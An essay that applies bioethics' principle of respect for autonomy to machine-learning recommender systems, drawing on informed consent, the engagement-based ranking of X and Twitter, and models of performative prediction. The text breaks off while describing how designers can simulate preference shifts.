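# Machine Learning and Personal Autonomy: the Bioethical Principle and the Case for Public Awareness in AI Regulation

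## What respect for autonomy means in bioethics

Personal autonomy is a person's capacity to form their own values and to decide and act by them. In bioethics, the branch of ethics that deals with medicine and research on human beings, scholars have spent about half a century working out how other people should respect that capacity. Much of this work is now relevant to software. For example, a streaming service with thousands of films may show a viewer only a few dozen, in an order computed by a recommender system, which is software that predicts how a person will respond to items and ranks them accordingly. Nobody forces the viewer to pick a particular film, and the viewer may well enjoy it, but the service's software has narrowed the options on grounds the viewer never sees.

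That software relies on machine learning, a way of building programs from examples instead of having a person write the rules. A developer sets up a model, which is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, and collects examples, in this case records of who watched what. A training procedure runs the examples through the model, measures how far its predictions are from what people actually did, and adjusts the numbers to reduce the error. After many rounds the model can make predictions for new cases, such as how likely this viewer is to watch that film tonight. The numbers capture statistical regularities, and nobody needs to know why people who like one film tend to like another. The viewer's behaviour this evening can then serve as training data for tomorrow. Other kinds of machine learning look for groupings in unlabelled data, or let a program try out actions and give it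 a numerical reward for some of them. In every kind, developers have to choose a measure of success, and a model can do very well by that measure even if the measure has little to do with what the viewer values.

Whether such a system leaves a person's choice intact depends on what counts as an intact choice. Medicine had to answer that question early for ugly reasons.

### From the Belmont Report to the four principles

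The Nuremberg Code, which dates from the trials after the Second World War, set standards for judging physicians who had experimented on concentration camp prisoners. In the United States, researchers in the Tuskegee study watched syphilis run its course in poor black men and withheld effective treatment long after it became generally available. In July 1974, a US law created a national commission to identify the basic principles for research on human subjects. The commission published them in the *Belmont Report* in April 1979.

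The commissioners settled on three principles: respect for persons, beneficence and justice. Respect for persons requires treating individuals as autonomous agents and protecting those whose autonomy is diminished. A researcher fails to treat someone as autonomous by dismissing their considered judgments, denying them the freedom to act on them, or, without a compelling reason, withholding information they need. The two requirements can conflict. For example, respect seems to require that prisoners have the same chance as anyone else to volunteer for research. But prison conditions may pressure them into studies they would otherwise refuse, and then respect seems to require protecting them.

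The commission's printing of the *Belmont Report* lists one philosopher on the professional staff, Tom L. Beauchamp. In the same year, 1979, Beauchamp and James Childress published *Principles of Biomedical Ethics*, which replaced the report's three principles with four: respect for autonomy, nonmaleficence (not doing harm), beneficence and justice. In *Forty Years of the Four Principles*, Shea (2020), a critic of this framework, calls it probably the most popular in biomedical ethics. The change from "respect for persons" to "respect for autonomy" narrowed the idea. People who cannot decide for themselves still have a claim to protection, but that claim now comes from the other principles.

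### Three conditions, two of them matters of degree

In their chapter *Respect for Autonomy*, Beauchamp and Childress assess individual choices rather than whether a person is autonomous in general. They consider a choice autonomous when the person acts intentionally, with understanding, and without controlling influences that determine the act. They designed this account to include the everyday choices of competent people, and they consider a theory unacceptable if its ideal is beyond the reach of ordinary choosers.

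An act is intentional if it matches the actor's own conception of what they are doing, even if they wish it were unnecessary or it turns out badly. An act is either intentional or not, but understanding and freedom from control come in degrees. Illness, immaturity or poor communication can reduce understanding, while outside pressure and internal states such as mental illness can weaken freedom from control. Many influences are not controlling. Beauchamp and Childress worry most about coercion and manipulation, though what makes influence manipulative is disputed.

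Two of the three conditions, understanding and freedom from influence, are matters of degree, so someone has to set a threshold. Beauchamp and Childress think the right threshold depends on the decision, such as whether to have surgery, which university to attend, or whom to hire. A person needs a substantial degree of both, but not full understanding or a total absence of influence. The viewer who picked the fourth film acted intentionally and knew roughly what the film was about, but did not know why it was in the second row. That gap hardly matters for a film, but it could be serious if the screen had ranked loans or medical treatments.

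A person may have all the abilities autonomy requires and still fail to use them. Someone who signs a consent form without reading it may have autonomously decided to trust the doctor, but they have not autonomously authorised the procedure, because they lack material information about it.

### What others owe

The principle creates a negative duty not to subject other people's autonomous actions to controlling constraints, and a positive duty to inform people and enable them to act autonomously. Beauchamp and Childress hold that professionals in health care and research must disclose information, check that the other person has understood it and is acting voluntarily, and foster good decision-making. They point out that many autonomous actions are possible only if other people make the options available.

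The negative duty applies to software fairly easily, since a company that controls its users' choices wrongs them whatever its business. The positive duty is harder to apply. A doctor owes patients explanations partly because they are ill, dependent and far less informed. The medical principle does not settle how much a streaming service owes its viewers on the same grounds.

Both duties are prima facie, which means they bind unless a weightier duty overrides them. Others may restrict a person's choices when those choices endanger public health, could harm innocent people, or require a scarce resource that no one can fund. Beauchamp and Childress describe a man with an incurable cancer who asked, "I don't have cancer, do I?" His physician told him he was as good as he had been ten years earlier. The lie infringed the man's autonomy, because he may have needed the truth to plan what to do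 next. Whether the benefit to him could justify the lie is controversial, and the principle of respect for autonomy alone is not enough to settle it.

### Consent, and the capacity to give it

Medicine puts the principle into practice mainly through informed consent, which is a competent person's voluntary authorisation, given with adequate understanding. Appelbaum (2007), in *Assessment of Patients' Competence to Consent to Treatment*, shows what this involves through the case of a 75-year-old woman with diabetes and a gangrenous ulcer on her left foot. Her surgeons recommend amputation below the knee, but she refuses, explaining that her life has been long enough and that she does not want to die with part of her body missing. An internist who has known her for 15 years worries that she has grown more confused over the past year and now seems depressed.

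According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision-Making Capacity*, many health professionals treat consent as a checklist of four conditions: the person has the capacity to decide, has been given the relevant information, has understood it, and chooses voluntarily. A refusal has to meet the same conditions. So the surgeons must tell the woman what is wrong with her foot, what the amputation is for, what it risks, and what the alternatives are, including doing nothing, and she must understand what they tell her. Nobody may pressure her either way, for instance by threatening to withdraw other care, which the *Belmont Report* gives as an example of undue influence.

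Only her capacity is still in doubt. The standard approach assesses four abilities and comes from work by Appelbaum and the psychologist Thomas Grisso, including *Assessing patients' capacities to consent to treatment* (1988). The first ability is to state a choice and keep to it. Frequent reversals caused by a psychiatric or neurological condition would count against her. To test understanding, the doctor asks her to explain the diagnosis and the options in her own words. Appreciation means accepting that the facts apply to her. If she could recite everything the surgeon said but insisted that her foot was healthy, she would understand without appreciating. To show reasoning, she compares the options and explains why one is better. The doctor assesses how she reaches her answer, not the answer itself, because patients have a right to make choices that others find unreasonable. Wanting to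 die with an intact body therefore counts as a reason, even though many people would reject it.

Appelbaum concludes that the woman is competent if she has all four abilities, and that neither depression nor mild cognitive impairment rules this out. Since her life is at stake, he would require a relatively high level of performance, and he recommends considering a psychiatric consultation. This is the "sliding scale", on which the required ability rises with the danger of the decision. Beauchamp and Childress object that a dangerous decision can be simple, and that a person does not become less able to make it because the stakes are higher. They argue that higher risk should require stronger evidence of ability, not greater ability. Appelbaum can reply that the sliding scale reflects how courts deal with such cases. Beauchamp and Childress's version is still better, because it makes the woman's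 capacity depend on her abilities and not on whether her doctors dislike the consequences of her decision.

Doctors often misjudge whether patients have the capacity to consent. In a study of 302 medical inpatients that Appelbaum cites, as many as 48 percent lacked capacity, and their treatment teams had identified only about a quarter of them. When five physicians rated videotaped assessments, their agreement was no better than chance, with a kappa of 0.14 (kappa measures agreement beyond chance, and 1 is perfect). In a related set of studies, giving physicians specific legal criteria raised kappa to 0.46.

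Clinicians and lawyers built the four-abilities model largely without a theory of autonomy, because the philosophers' theories were too abstract to turn into tests and usually too demanding. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out, this leaves open whether a competent decision is an autonomous one.

### Whether the desire is one's own

Suppose the woman passes on all four abilities, but her wish to die comes from a depression that began last year. Is the wish her own? The three conditions address this only by mentioning internal control. Harry Frankfurt, in a 1971 paper, and later Gerald Dworkin made the question central. People have desires about their desires. A smoker can want a cigarette (a first-order desire) and also want not to want it (a second-order desire). Dworkin defined autonomy as the capacity to reflect critically on one's first-order desires and to accept them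 or try to change them in light of higher-order values. On this view, a smoker who lights up against their own second-order desire acts intentionally and knows exactly what they are doing, but is not self-governing.

Beauchamp and Childress raise two objections to the theory. First, the second-order desire may itself be a product of the first-order desire. A strong enough craving for alcohol can bring a person to approve of drinking, and that approval doesn't show that the drinking is autonomous. Second, the theory excludes too much. Most shoppers have never reflected on their desire for snack foods, but it would be odd to conclude that nobody need respect their choice to buy them. They add a case from the philosopher Agnieszka Jaworska, in which a patient had always said he would refuse invasive treatment at the end of life but wants the extra days when the time comes. His choice still seems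 to be his own even though it goes against his settled values.

The second objection has a good answer. Prunkl (2022), in *Human autonomy in the age of artificial intelligence*, discusses John Christman's version, in which a desire is authentic if the person would not feel alienated from it after reflecting on it critically. The shopper's desire for crisps can therefore be authentic even if they never reflected on it. The first objection is harder to answer, because whatever shaped the desire may also have shaped the reflection. Prunkl concludes that watching what users do cannot show whether software manipulates them. The viewing record is the same whether someone starts a fifth episode at one in the morning happily or while wishing they did not want to. Someone has to give users the chance to reflect, and then ask whether they endorse what they did.

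### The social conditions of self-government

Other critics think this account of autonomy is too individualistic. People acquire their values and their confidence in making decisions from others, and oppressive relationships can damage both. Accounts that include this social influence are called relational. Laitinen and Sahlgren (2021), in *AI Systems and Respect for Human Autonomy*, count recognition by others and self-respect as parts of autonomy, alongside the capacities for self-government and their exercise. They treat material, legal, cultural and informational resources as preconditions. They ground the right to respect for one's autonomy in the potential for self-government, including potential that others have blocked. If only people who are in fact autonomous had this right, someone raised never to make decisions would have no grounds for complaint. They contrast autonomy with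 heteronomy, which is being governed by something other than one's own judgment, such as a manipulator, blind obedience to tradition, or one's own unexamined whims.

A related criticism comes from African philosophy. In *Beyond Abstract Compliance*, Amugongo, Asino and Bidwell (2026) draw on the Ubuntu tradition, in which relationships make someone a person. They endorse Behrens's argument that "respect for autonomy" rests on an individualistic worldview. Behrens would replace it with "respect for persons", the phrase the commission used in 1979.

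Beauchamp and Childress answer the charge of individualism by arguing that a right to choose carries no duty to choose. They discuss a survey of 800 elderly Americans in which 87 percent of European Americans, but only 47 percent of Korean Americans, believed that a patient should be told of a diagnosis of metastatic cancer. The researchers took this as evidence against the ideal of patient autonomy, but they also recommended that doctors ask each patient whether to inform and consult them or their family, which leaves that choice to the patient. Choosing to defer to a family, a church or a doctor can be autonomous. This reply works well against the charge of individualism, but less well where the willingness to defer results from oppression. Beauchamp and Childress mostly treat that problem under their principle of justice.

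### O'Neill's objection

Onora O'Neill, a British philosopher in the Kantian tradition, made a different criticism in *Autonomy and Trust in Bioethics* (2002). She argued that what medicine calls patient autonomy is usually only a right to accept or refuse the treatments offered, with a signed form as the evidence that it was respected. Kant used autonomy to mean acting on principles that everyone could adopt, but bioethics had reduced it to consent. Rebecca Walker makes a related criticism in an essay that Shea summarises. She argues that Beauchamp and Childress, by concentrating on autonomous choices, leave out much of what respect for persons involves, and that their theory supports informed consent less than readers tend to assume.

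The best reply to O'Neill is that hospitals, not the principle itself, reduced autonomy to consent. Beauchamp and Childress deny that consent is always necessary, since emergencies can be an exception, or always sufficient, since research that offers too little benefit for its risks is wrong even if people consent to it. An unread form fails their standard. They also hold that respect for autonomy requires, in some contexts, building up people's capacity to choose, which no form can do. This answers O'Neill's objection to the theory but does little to fix the practice, because disclosure and signatures are easy to record and understanding is not. The same problem arises outside medicine when people click "accept" on a page of terms to watch a film.

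### Several worries under one name

Official guidelines on AI now constantly appeal to "human autonomy", but Prunkl shows that the term's meaning varies among them. The European Commission's expert group asks for systems that do not unjustifiably coerce, deceive or manipulate people. Other bodies ask for human control over autonomous machines or for safeguards on human decision-making power, and some leave the term undefined. These meanings call for quite different measures. For example, rules that protect voters from online manipulation do not give passengers authority over a driverless car.

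Prunkl sorts the worries into two groups, authenticity and agency. Authenticity concerns whether a person's beliefs, values and motives are their own. She lists three risks to it: manipulation, deception, and preferences that gradually adapt to whatever options are on display. Agency concerns whether the person can act on those beliefs and values, with meaningful options to choose from. AI systems may threaten agency by closing off opportunities (as when a biased algorithm keeps people from health care), by enabling surveillance, by overriding people for their own good, or by taking over so many decisions that people lose the competence to make them.

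Together with the conditions from bioethics, this gives a test with four questions to put to any particular system:

- Does it affect the options a person has, or the options they see as open to them?
- Does it affect what they understand about those options, including why these ones are in front of them?
- Does it affect their freedom from control, which takes in influence over what they come to want?
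- Does it affect their capacity to decide, now or after years of use?

Influencing a person's options does not necessarily harm them. The film screen affects the viewer's options, but nobody could choose from thousands of unsorted titles, and a good ranking may help the viewer find what they care about. The woman with the gangrenous foot also depended on other people to set out her options, and her surgeons had a duty to explain all of them, including the one they advised against.

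## How a recommender chooses what a person sees

A recommender system builds its list of what to show a person from predictions, whereas a surgeon can say why each option is on a patient's list. On a large platform, the system has to leave out nearly everything. About 42 million daily users of X, formerly Twitter, write some 400 million posts a day, and each reads only a few hundred, according to *Designing social media content recommendation algorithms for societal good*.

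### From a log of behaviour to a ranked list

X is a useful example because the company has published much of the code behind its "For You" feed. According to X (2026), when a user opens the feed, the system first fetches a record of the accounts they follow and the posts they recently liked, replied to or shared. Engineers call this recorded behaviour "engagement", and most platforms measure their success by it.

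The system then collects candidates, which are posts it might show. Some are recent posts from accounts the user follows, and the rest come from a search across the whole platform. In that search, one model turns the user's history into a list of numbers, another turns each post into a list of the same length, and the system picks the posts whose numbers best match the user's. It measures the match by multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding up the results. Bekavac and Mayer (2026), in *A Code-Level Audit of X*, traced an earlier version of the code, released in 2025, and put the number of candidates at about 1,700. Filters remove duplicates, old posts, posts the user has already seen, and posts from accounts the user has blocked or muted.

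Next, a model predicts how likely this user is to respond to each remaining post in each of 15 ways, such as liking it, replying, lingering on it, or blocking its author. The system combines the predictions into one number:

score = w₁ × P(action₁) + w₂ × P(action₂) + … + w₁₅ × P(action₁₅)

Here P is the predicted probability of an action and w is the weight the company gives that action. Likes and reposts have positive weights, while blocks, mutes and reports have negative ones. After a few corrections, such as stopping one author from filling the screen, the system sorts the posts by score and shows the top of the list.

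The predictions come from data, but the company sets the weights. X publishes the formula without the weights' values. Bekavac and Mayer found that the 2025 code also omitted them. It set all 30 weights to a default of zero, and the real values were stored elsewhere. An outsider could see which reactions the system predicted but not how much each one counted. Documentation from 2023 showed that a reply then counted as much as 27 likes, or 150 if the post's author reacted to it.

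### How the weights decide the outcome

In a hypothetical case, a man is trying to stop gambling, and three candidates are left in his feed: a poker stream, a budgeting course and a post from a friend. The system scores each one as P(click) + 0.5 × expected minutes. The company then adds a third term, 3 × P(he later says it was worth his time).

| Item | P(click) | Expected minutes | First score | P(worth his time) | New score |
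|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Poker stream | 0.30 | 6 | 3.30 | 0.1 | 3.60 |
| Budgeting course | 0.10 | 3 | 1.60 | 0.9 | 4.30 |
| Friend's post | 0.40 | 1 | 0.90 | 0.7 | 3.00 |

Under the first rule, the poker stream wins easily because of the minutes he would spend on it. He is more likely to click on his friend's post, but it would hold him for only a minute. Under the second rule, the course comes first, although the man and the predictions about his clicks and minutes are the same. If the new weight were 2 instead of 3, the poker stream would still come first, by 3.50 to 3.40. Somebody at the company has to decide how much the man's later judgement should count against his behaviour in the moment, and he has no say in that decision under either rule.

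Platforms add terms of this kind. Meta's *Adapting the Facebook Reels RecSys AI Model Based on User Feedback* (2026) describes a ranking that moved beyond likes and watch time by asking users about the videos they had seen. PPC Land's *Meta shifts Facebook Reels beyond engagement metrics with new user survey model* (2026) quotes the question, "How well does this video match your interests?", which users answer on a five-point scale. According to Meta figures reported by Social Media Today, recommendations matched people's true interests 48.3 percent of the time before the change and more than 70 percent after it. That looks like a real improvement, but the wording of the question limits what the answers can show, since a man who is trying to give up gambling could truthfully answer that a poker video matches his interests very well.

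Meta also says that the change raised engagement and retention (the share of users who come back). *Retentive Relevance* (2025) reports similar results from experiments on a social media platform, along with less exposure to low-quality content. So a company can sometimes profit from surveying its users. *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking* (Cunningham and colleagues, 2024) summarises a workshop of 18 experts, most of them tied to large platforms, who saw much unrealised potential in such signals. One obstacle is that platforms collect far fewer survey answers than clicks, so they have far less data for predicting those answers.

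### Exploration and the decision space

After a month of showing the man poker, the system has good data on how he responds to poker and almost none on how he would respond to a gardening video. It can exploit its data by showing the items with the best predicted scores, or explore by showing items whose scores are uncertain and recording how he responds. A simple compromise is to fill most places with the top-scoring items and keep, say, one in twenty for experiments. The drawback of exploring is that many of the experiments will bore him today, while any benefit comes later.

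Subías-Beltrán, Pujol and colleagues (2023), in *Respect for Autonomy in the Machine Learning Pipeline*, say that developers commonly favour exploitation for commercial reasons, and that this reduces users' autonomy. Their argument depends on the idea of a decision space, the set of options a person sees as open to them. A person choosing from a screen may assume it shows every option. If the budgeting course never rises above fortieth place, the man never considers it, even to reject it.

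Subías-Beltrán and colleagues argue for a mechanism but do not measure how large the effect is. It probably matters most for options people don't know to look for, because someone who already wants a budgeting course can search for one. More exploration would not always help, because a slot reserved for experiments could just as well show this man a sports-betting channel.

### Why clicks are poor evidence of what people want

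The first scoring rule treats the man's behaviour as a guide to his preferences, an assumption economists call revealed preference. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022), in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, question it using the example of a bowl of crisps at a party. A guest eats nearly all of them without noticing. The host concludes that the guest loves crisps and refills the bowl, but the guest was hoping someone would move it out of reach. The same inference would probably have been right for a bowl of salad.

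Their model divides the user into two decision-makers. System 1 is impulsive and takes the next item whenever the current one appeals to it. System 2 thinks ahead, and the model counts its preferences as the user's real ones. Items arrive one at a time, and four quantities matter:

- v is the average value of an item to system 2, as long as it is still interested.
- W is what the user gives up with each item, namely the value of doing something else.
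- q is the probability that system 2 is still interested after an item.
- p is the probability that an item hooks system 1, so that the user carries on whatever system 2 would prefer. Kleinberg and his co-authors call this "moreishness".

For a user who visits at all, the expected length of a session, in items, is

1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

and its expected net benefit to system 2 is

(v − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p).

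The first term in each formula covers the time when system 2 prefers to stay, and the second covers the time afterward, when system 2 prefers to leave but system 1 continues.

For example, let v = 2, W = 1 and q = 0.9. With no moreishness (p = 0), the user stays for 10 items and gains 10. If the platform finds content with p = 0.9, the session grows to 19 items and the gain falls to 1. At p = 10/11, the session reaches 20 items and the gain is zero. Above that value of p, a visit does more harm than good, so system 2, which anticipates this, stops visiting. The platform's engineers would see usage climb steadily until the user abruptly quit.

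If the platform had instead improved its content, leaving p at zero and raising q to 0.95, the session would again last 20 items on average, but the user would gain 20. A platform that measures only session length can't distinguish these two cases.

Even a platform that wants its users to be happy goes wrong in Kleinberg and colleagues' model, because it can observe only what they do. If the more moreish items are also sufficiently more valuable to system 2, a certain amount of moreishness makes the user better off, but maximising engagement pushes moreishness beyond that level until the benefit is gone.

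The model proves that engagement can be misleading, but not that engagement is usually misleading. It also defines one of the two selves as the real one, much as Frankfurt and Dworkin give authority to second-order desires, so critics of their view will object here too. The model does, however, challenge a common assumption, that each user has a single utility function, or one consistent measure of benefit. In *Recommendation and Temptation*, Anwar, Dhillon and Schoenebeck (2024) also identify this assumption as a core premise of current design.

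### What Twitter's ranking amplified

*Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2025) tests whether engagement misleads in practice. The researchers recruited 806 American Twitter users in February 2023 and had them install a browser extension that collected the first ten tweets Twitter's engagement-based ranking would have shown each person. For comparison, they took the ten most recent tweets from the accounts that person followed. This chronological comparison matters because people who follow angry accounts will see angry tweets under any ranking. Participants then answered questions about all the tweets in random order, including whether they wanted to see tweets like each one.

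The study's results are in standard deviations (SD), a measure of how widely the ratings of the chronological tweets varied. Tweets from the ranked feed expressed more anger (0.47 SD overall and 0.75 SD among political tweets). They were more partisan and more hostile to the reader's political opponents (0.24 SD each), and readers felt worse about those opponents after reading them (0.17 SD). Readers also felt angrier, sadder, more anxious and slightly happier.

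People wanted the political tweets in the ranked feed less than those in the chronological feed, by 0.18 standard deviations. Yet Twitter's experiments had found that the ranked feed kept people on the site longer, a pattern Kleinberg's model predicts. Across all tweets, people slightly preferred the ranked selection, by 0.06 standard deviations. So engagement was some evidence of what people wanted, but it was weak, and weakest for political tweets.

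Milli and colleagues then re-ranked each person's roughly twenty tweets by that person's answers and kept the top ten. The resulting selection was less angry and less partisan, but the drop in partisanship came almost entirely from having fewer tweets from the other side. The share of tweets attacking the other side stayed about the same. Ranking by what people say they want can therefore narrow their options too. With only twenty tweets to choose from, half of them picked for engagement, the test could not show what a platform might do with millions. The participants were also younger and more often Democrats than Twitter users generally, and the study measured them at only one point in time. In experiments on Facebook and Instagram that lasted up to three months, other researchers found that ranking had no significant effect on how people felt about the opposing side.

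Later work on the same platform suggests a partial explanation for the mismatch. In *Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions*, Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues (2026) asked 715 American users about their basic values, such as caring, tradition and security, and measured which values the posts in their feeds expressed. On a scale from −1 to 1, the posts of followed accounts agreed with users' values at 0.30, but what the ranking amplified ran against those values, at −0.15. Users' likes and reposts fitted their values fairly well. Their replies fitted much less well, and Democrats' replies ran slightly against their values. People reply to things that annoy them, so a system that counts a reply as worth up to 27 likes will tend to show them more of those things. Epstein and colleagues note that they have not tested this explanation causally, and only 149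 participants supplied the data on personal engagement. In a replication, the ranking again ran against Democrats' values but very slightly with Republicans'.

### The case that recommenders serve autonomy

People would not necessarily be freer without recommenders. In *Are You Sure This is What You Really Want?*, Lara and del Valle (2026) present the case for recommenders before criticising it. Nobody can examine everything on offer, so a system that finds what a person would like gives them options they would never otherwise have had. It also saves time, and having time to use as one wishes is part of being free. The person can always decline its suggestions.

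Research on consumers supports the point about overload. Jacoby and colleagues proposed in 1974 that more information improves decisions up to a point and then makes them worse, according to *Decision-aware User Simulation Agent for Evaluating Conversational Recommender Systems* (2026). A later meta-analysis found that people who are less sure of their preferences suffer more from overload, so those who most need a shorter list may also be the easiest to steer with one. Users value the help. In a survey reported in *Hesitation and Tolerance in Recommender Systems* (2024), 62 percent favoured recommenders for making good use of spare moments and 42 percent prioritised saving time.

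*The Value of Personalized Recommendations* (Zielnicki, Aridor and colleagues, 2025) combined a statistical model with an experiment that altered Netflix's recommendations. It found that most of the extra viewing from recommendations came from matching titles to people, not from mere exposure, and that moderately popular titles gained the most. All the researchers had worked for Netflix as employees or contractors. A more basic limitation is that the study measures viewing, and as the crisps example shows, people may watch more without getting more of what they want.

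Studies have found different effects of recommendations on people's choices. *A survey on the impacts of recommender systems* (2024) describes research on two Chinese shopping sites, Jingdong and Taobao, in which recommendations reinforced shoppers' existing preferences and led them to products that experts judged to be worse. It also describes a field experiment in which recommendations led shoppers to consider a more varied set of products. The effect seems to depend on the system and the setting, which is a reason to doubt sweeping claims on either side.

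The claim about declining is true of any single item, since the man can scroll past the poker stream. But declining the ranking that put it there is harder, unless the service offers a different one, as EU law requires of the largest platforms.

### Influence without consent

In *Respect for Human Autonomy in Recommender Systems*, Varshney (2020) applies the bioethical principle of autonomy to recommenders. Varshney follows Beauchamp and Childress, for whom autonomy requires both liberty, which is independence from controlling influences, and agency, which is the capacity for intentional action. Varshney argues that recommenders deprive users of liberty by controlling their behaviour, and often of agency because users give no informed consent and face a take-it-or-leave-it offer.

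The first half of this argument is too hasty, because Beauchamp and Childress count an influence as controlling only if it determines what the person does, and a ranked list rarely does that. The objection about consent is stronger, but it concerns understanding and voluntariness, not whether people act intentionally.

Varshney concedes that the benefits are hard to separate from the drawbacks. A system that never intervenes can't gather the information it needs to personalise well, and tools that save effort can also change the work. In one experiment, for example, people who used predictive text wrote more briefly and more predictably. Varshney therefore wants to measure the trade-off with a psychological questionnaire, the Index of Autonomous Functioning. It measures how far people act in line with their values, take an interest in their own experience, and resist control by others. The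 scores would be averaged over many users to rate the system instead of the person.

Measuring how recommenders affect autonomy would be better than just asserting that they are good or bad for it. But the questionnaire relies on self-reports, and Laitinen and Sahlgren distinguish autonomy from the sense of being autonomous, which can be mistaken. A feed that made its users feel in control might score well whether or not they were. The same caution applies to an interview study that Lara and del Valle cite in defence of recommenders, in which internet users said they never lost control to such systems.

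### Systems that infer, systems that ask, and a Socratic alternative

Lara and del Valle sort recommenders by how they find out what a person wants. The most common kind, which they call conjectural, infers preferences from behaviour. It assumes that people's choices show their tastes and that someone who liked one thing will like similar things. Their main objection is that it can't detect which preferences a person wants to have. If someone has been thinking for months about changing their habits, the system still has the old habits on record and keeps basing its recommendations on them.

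Some conjectural systems group users with similar records and recommend what others in the group liked. This shows users new items, but the groups may mean nothing to the people in them. Lara and del Valle imagine a cluster of single fathers aged 43 who own cats and iPhones and have watched *The Matrix* three times. A man in that cluster might recognise himself in some of the description, but he never chose it to describe who he is.

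Interrogative recommenders ask users about their preferences, usually by requesting a rating. Being asked makes people stop and think, but they can rate only what they have seen. A viewer who is shown only romantic films cannot use ratings to say that she would like to become someone who watches historical ones. A system could ask about categories instead, but someone else chooses the categories, and the system may still favour popular items within them. Other designs let users edit the profile the system holds on them, or switch between a mode for finding one thing quickly and a mode for exploring.

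Their own proposal is a Socratic recommender, a chatbot that asks the user which preferences to keep. In their sample dialogue, a user asks for a film. The system first lists five preferences that his past choices seem to reflect, including a taste for philosophically rich films over easy entertainment. He objects to one and says he also likes action and visual effects. The system adds this to the list, points out that it conflicts with the taste for philosophy, and says it will weight all the preferences equally unless he ranks them. It makes a recommendation only after he puts philosophy first. In the gambling case, a system like this could ask the man whether he wants to keep seeing poker and take his answer into account, which the first scoring rule cannot do.

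### Paternalism and burden

One worry is that such a system would keep pushing people towards respectable tastes. Lara and del Valle reply that it must use formal criteria and never rank the preferences themselves. It would check whether a person's preferences are coherent, and whether the person knows the likely consequences and has considered alternatives. Lara and del Valle admit that this is not neutral, since it assumes a view of what good deliberation is, but they think it leaves users to judge their own preferences.

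The gambling case is a fair test of that reply. If the man thinks it over and says he still wants the poker, a Socratic recommender has to show it to him, whereas a paternalistic one would not, so the proposal passes on this point. It is weaker on the choice of questions, because someone has to decide which tensions are worth raising. A system that questions people about poker but never about hours of celebrity news is biased even if it recommends nothing. The opening list is also a problem, because it comes from the same behavioural record that Lara and del Valle distrust. This man's list would probably begin with a liking for poker, and he would have to contradict it when he is least inclined to.

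The burden on users is harder to deal with. Few people want a long discussion with a chatbot before a film, and Lara and del Valle concede that users may prefer something smoother. They suggest that many would find the feature attractive, that people are more strongly motivated by preferences they have reasons for, and that anyone who dislikes it could turn it off. They report no trial of the design, so the first two points are guesses. Letting people turn it off helps answer the charge of paternalism but weakens the remedy, because the people most often led by system 1 may be the first to do so. Lara and del Valle also acknowledge that companies that earn money from attention have little reason to build the feature. These companies might have a reason to build a corrupted version, because a chatbot that gets people to talk about their deepest preferences also collects excellent data for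 predicting what will hold their attention.

A more modest version would avoid much of the burden. Bioethics does not require the same depth of understanding for every decision, and a recommender need not prompt people about every film. It could prompt them once, at a calm moment, for their preferences on the few subjects where their habits and intentions are likely to conflict, such as gambling, alcohol or dieting, and follow those preferences until they change them. For the man in the example, one question about poker would be more useful than a hundred ratings of individual videos, but only if the company gave his answer weight in the score.

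## How predictions change the preferences they predict

A month of poker streams may change how much the gambler likes poker. The scoring rules above don't account for this, because they treat his interest as a fixed quantity that a platform measures well or badly. If the streams do change his interest, the platform is measuring something it helped to produce, and it uses that measurement to train the next version of its model.

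### Performative prediction

In *Performative Prediction*, Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020) formalized this loop mathematically. They call a prediction "performative" if using it changes the thing it predicts. For example, a bank that expects a customer to default may charge a high interest rate, which makes default more likely. They also mention recommendations, which shape what people prefer and so what they consume.

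Ordinary machine learning assumes that the data come from a fixed distribution D, a description of how often each kind of case occurs. Perdomo and colleagues replace D with D(θ). Here θ stands for the model's adjustable numbers, and D(θ) is the distribution that results when someone puts that model to use. Developers usually respond to changing data by retraining, which means choosing

θ_new = the θ that minimises the average of ℓ(Z; θ), with cases Z drawn from D(θ_old)

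where ℓ measures the model's error on a case. A model is "performatively stable" if retraining returns the same model. In other words, it is the best fit to the data it brings about.

Some invented numbers show how this works. Suppose the man's measured interest in poker, on a scale from 0 to 1, is

interest = 0.2 + 0.6 × (share of his feed given to poker)

and the system sets that share to his last measured interest. He starts at 0.20, so poker gets a fifth of the feed, and his interest rises to 0.2 + 0.6 × 0.20 = 0.32. The next two rounds take it to 0.39 and 0.44, and it settles at 0.50. At that point the system predicts 0.50, gives half the feed to poker, and measures 0.50. The prediction is exactly right, and further retraining changes nothing. If he had started at 0.90, he would have drifted down to the same place.

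The loop settles because 0.6 is less than 1, so each round closes 40 percent of the remaining distance. If the number were 1.2, poker would soon fill the whole feed. Perdomo and colleagues prove more generally that retraining converges quickly to a stable model if the error measure is well behaved (smooth and strongly convex) and the data do not react too strongly to small changes in the model. If any of these conditions fails, retraining may never settle.

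### Why a correct prediction proves so little

The definition of stability does not include what the man wants. He is trying to stop gambling, but the system stabilises with poker filling half his feed. The numbers would be the same if the topic were gardening and he were delighted with his new hobby. An auditor who compared predictions with behaviour would find no error in either case. The platform could truthfully say that it shows him poker in proportion to his interest, but his interest would be only 0.20 if it showed him none.

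*Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (2025) generalizes this point. A predictor can shape the data and still make predictions that are computationally indistinguishable from the true outcomes, so no practical test can tell them apart.

Pursuing accuracy can even favour more influence on users. Perdomo and colleagues distinguish a stable model from an "optimal" one, which has the lowest possible error after accounting for its own effect on the data. Their example is a coin whose bias depends on the prediction. In a version with clicks and invented numbers, a group of users would click 70 percent of the time if predictions had no effect on them. The stable model predicts 75 percent, and 75 percent click. The optimal model predicts 83 percent, and 77 percent click. The optimal model overestimates clicks, but its average squared error is slightly lower (0.183 against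 0.188) because people who nearly always click are easier to predict than people who are about as likely to click as not. A developer who minimised error in this way would therefore have a reason to make users more predictable. The difference is small here, and Perdomo and colleagues prove that under suitable conditions stable and optimal models are always close together.

### Simulating the change before launch

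*Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (Carroll, Dragan and colleagues, 2022) proposes a way for designers to estimate how a recommender would change people's preferences before they launch it. The designers train a model on logs of what an existing recommender showed people and what they chose. The model learns to infer each person's current preferences and how those preferences change. The designers then test a new recommender on simulated people. The recommender shows a list, the simulated person picks something, the model updates that person's preferences, and the cycle repeats.

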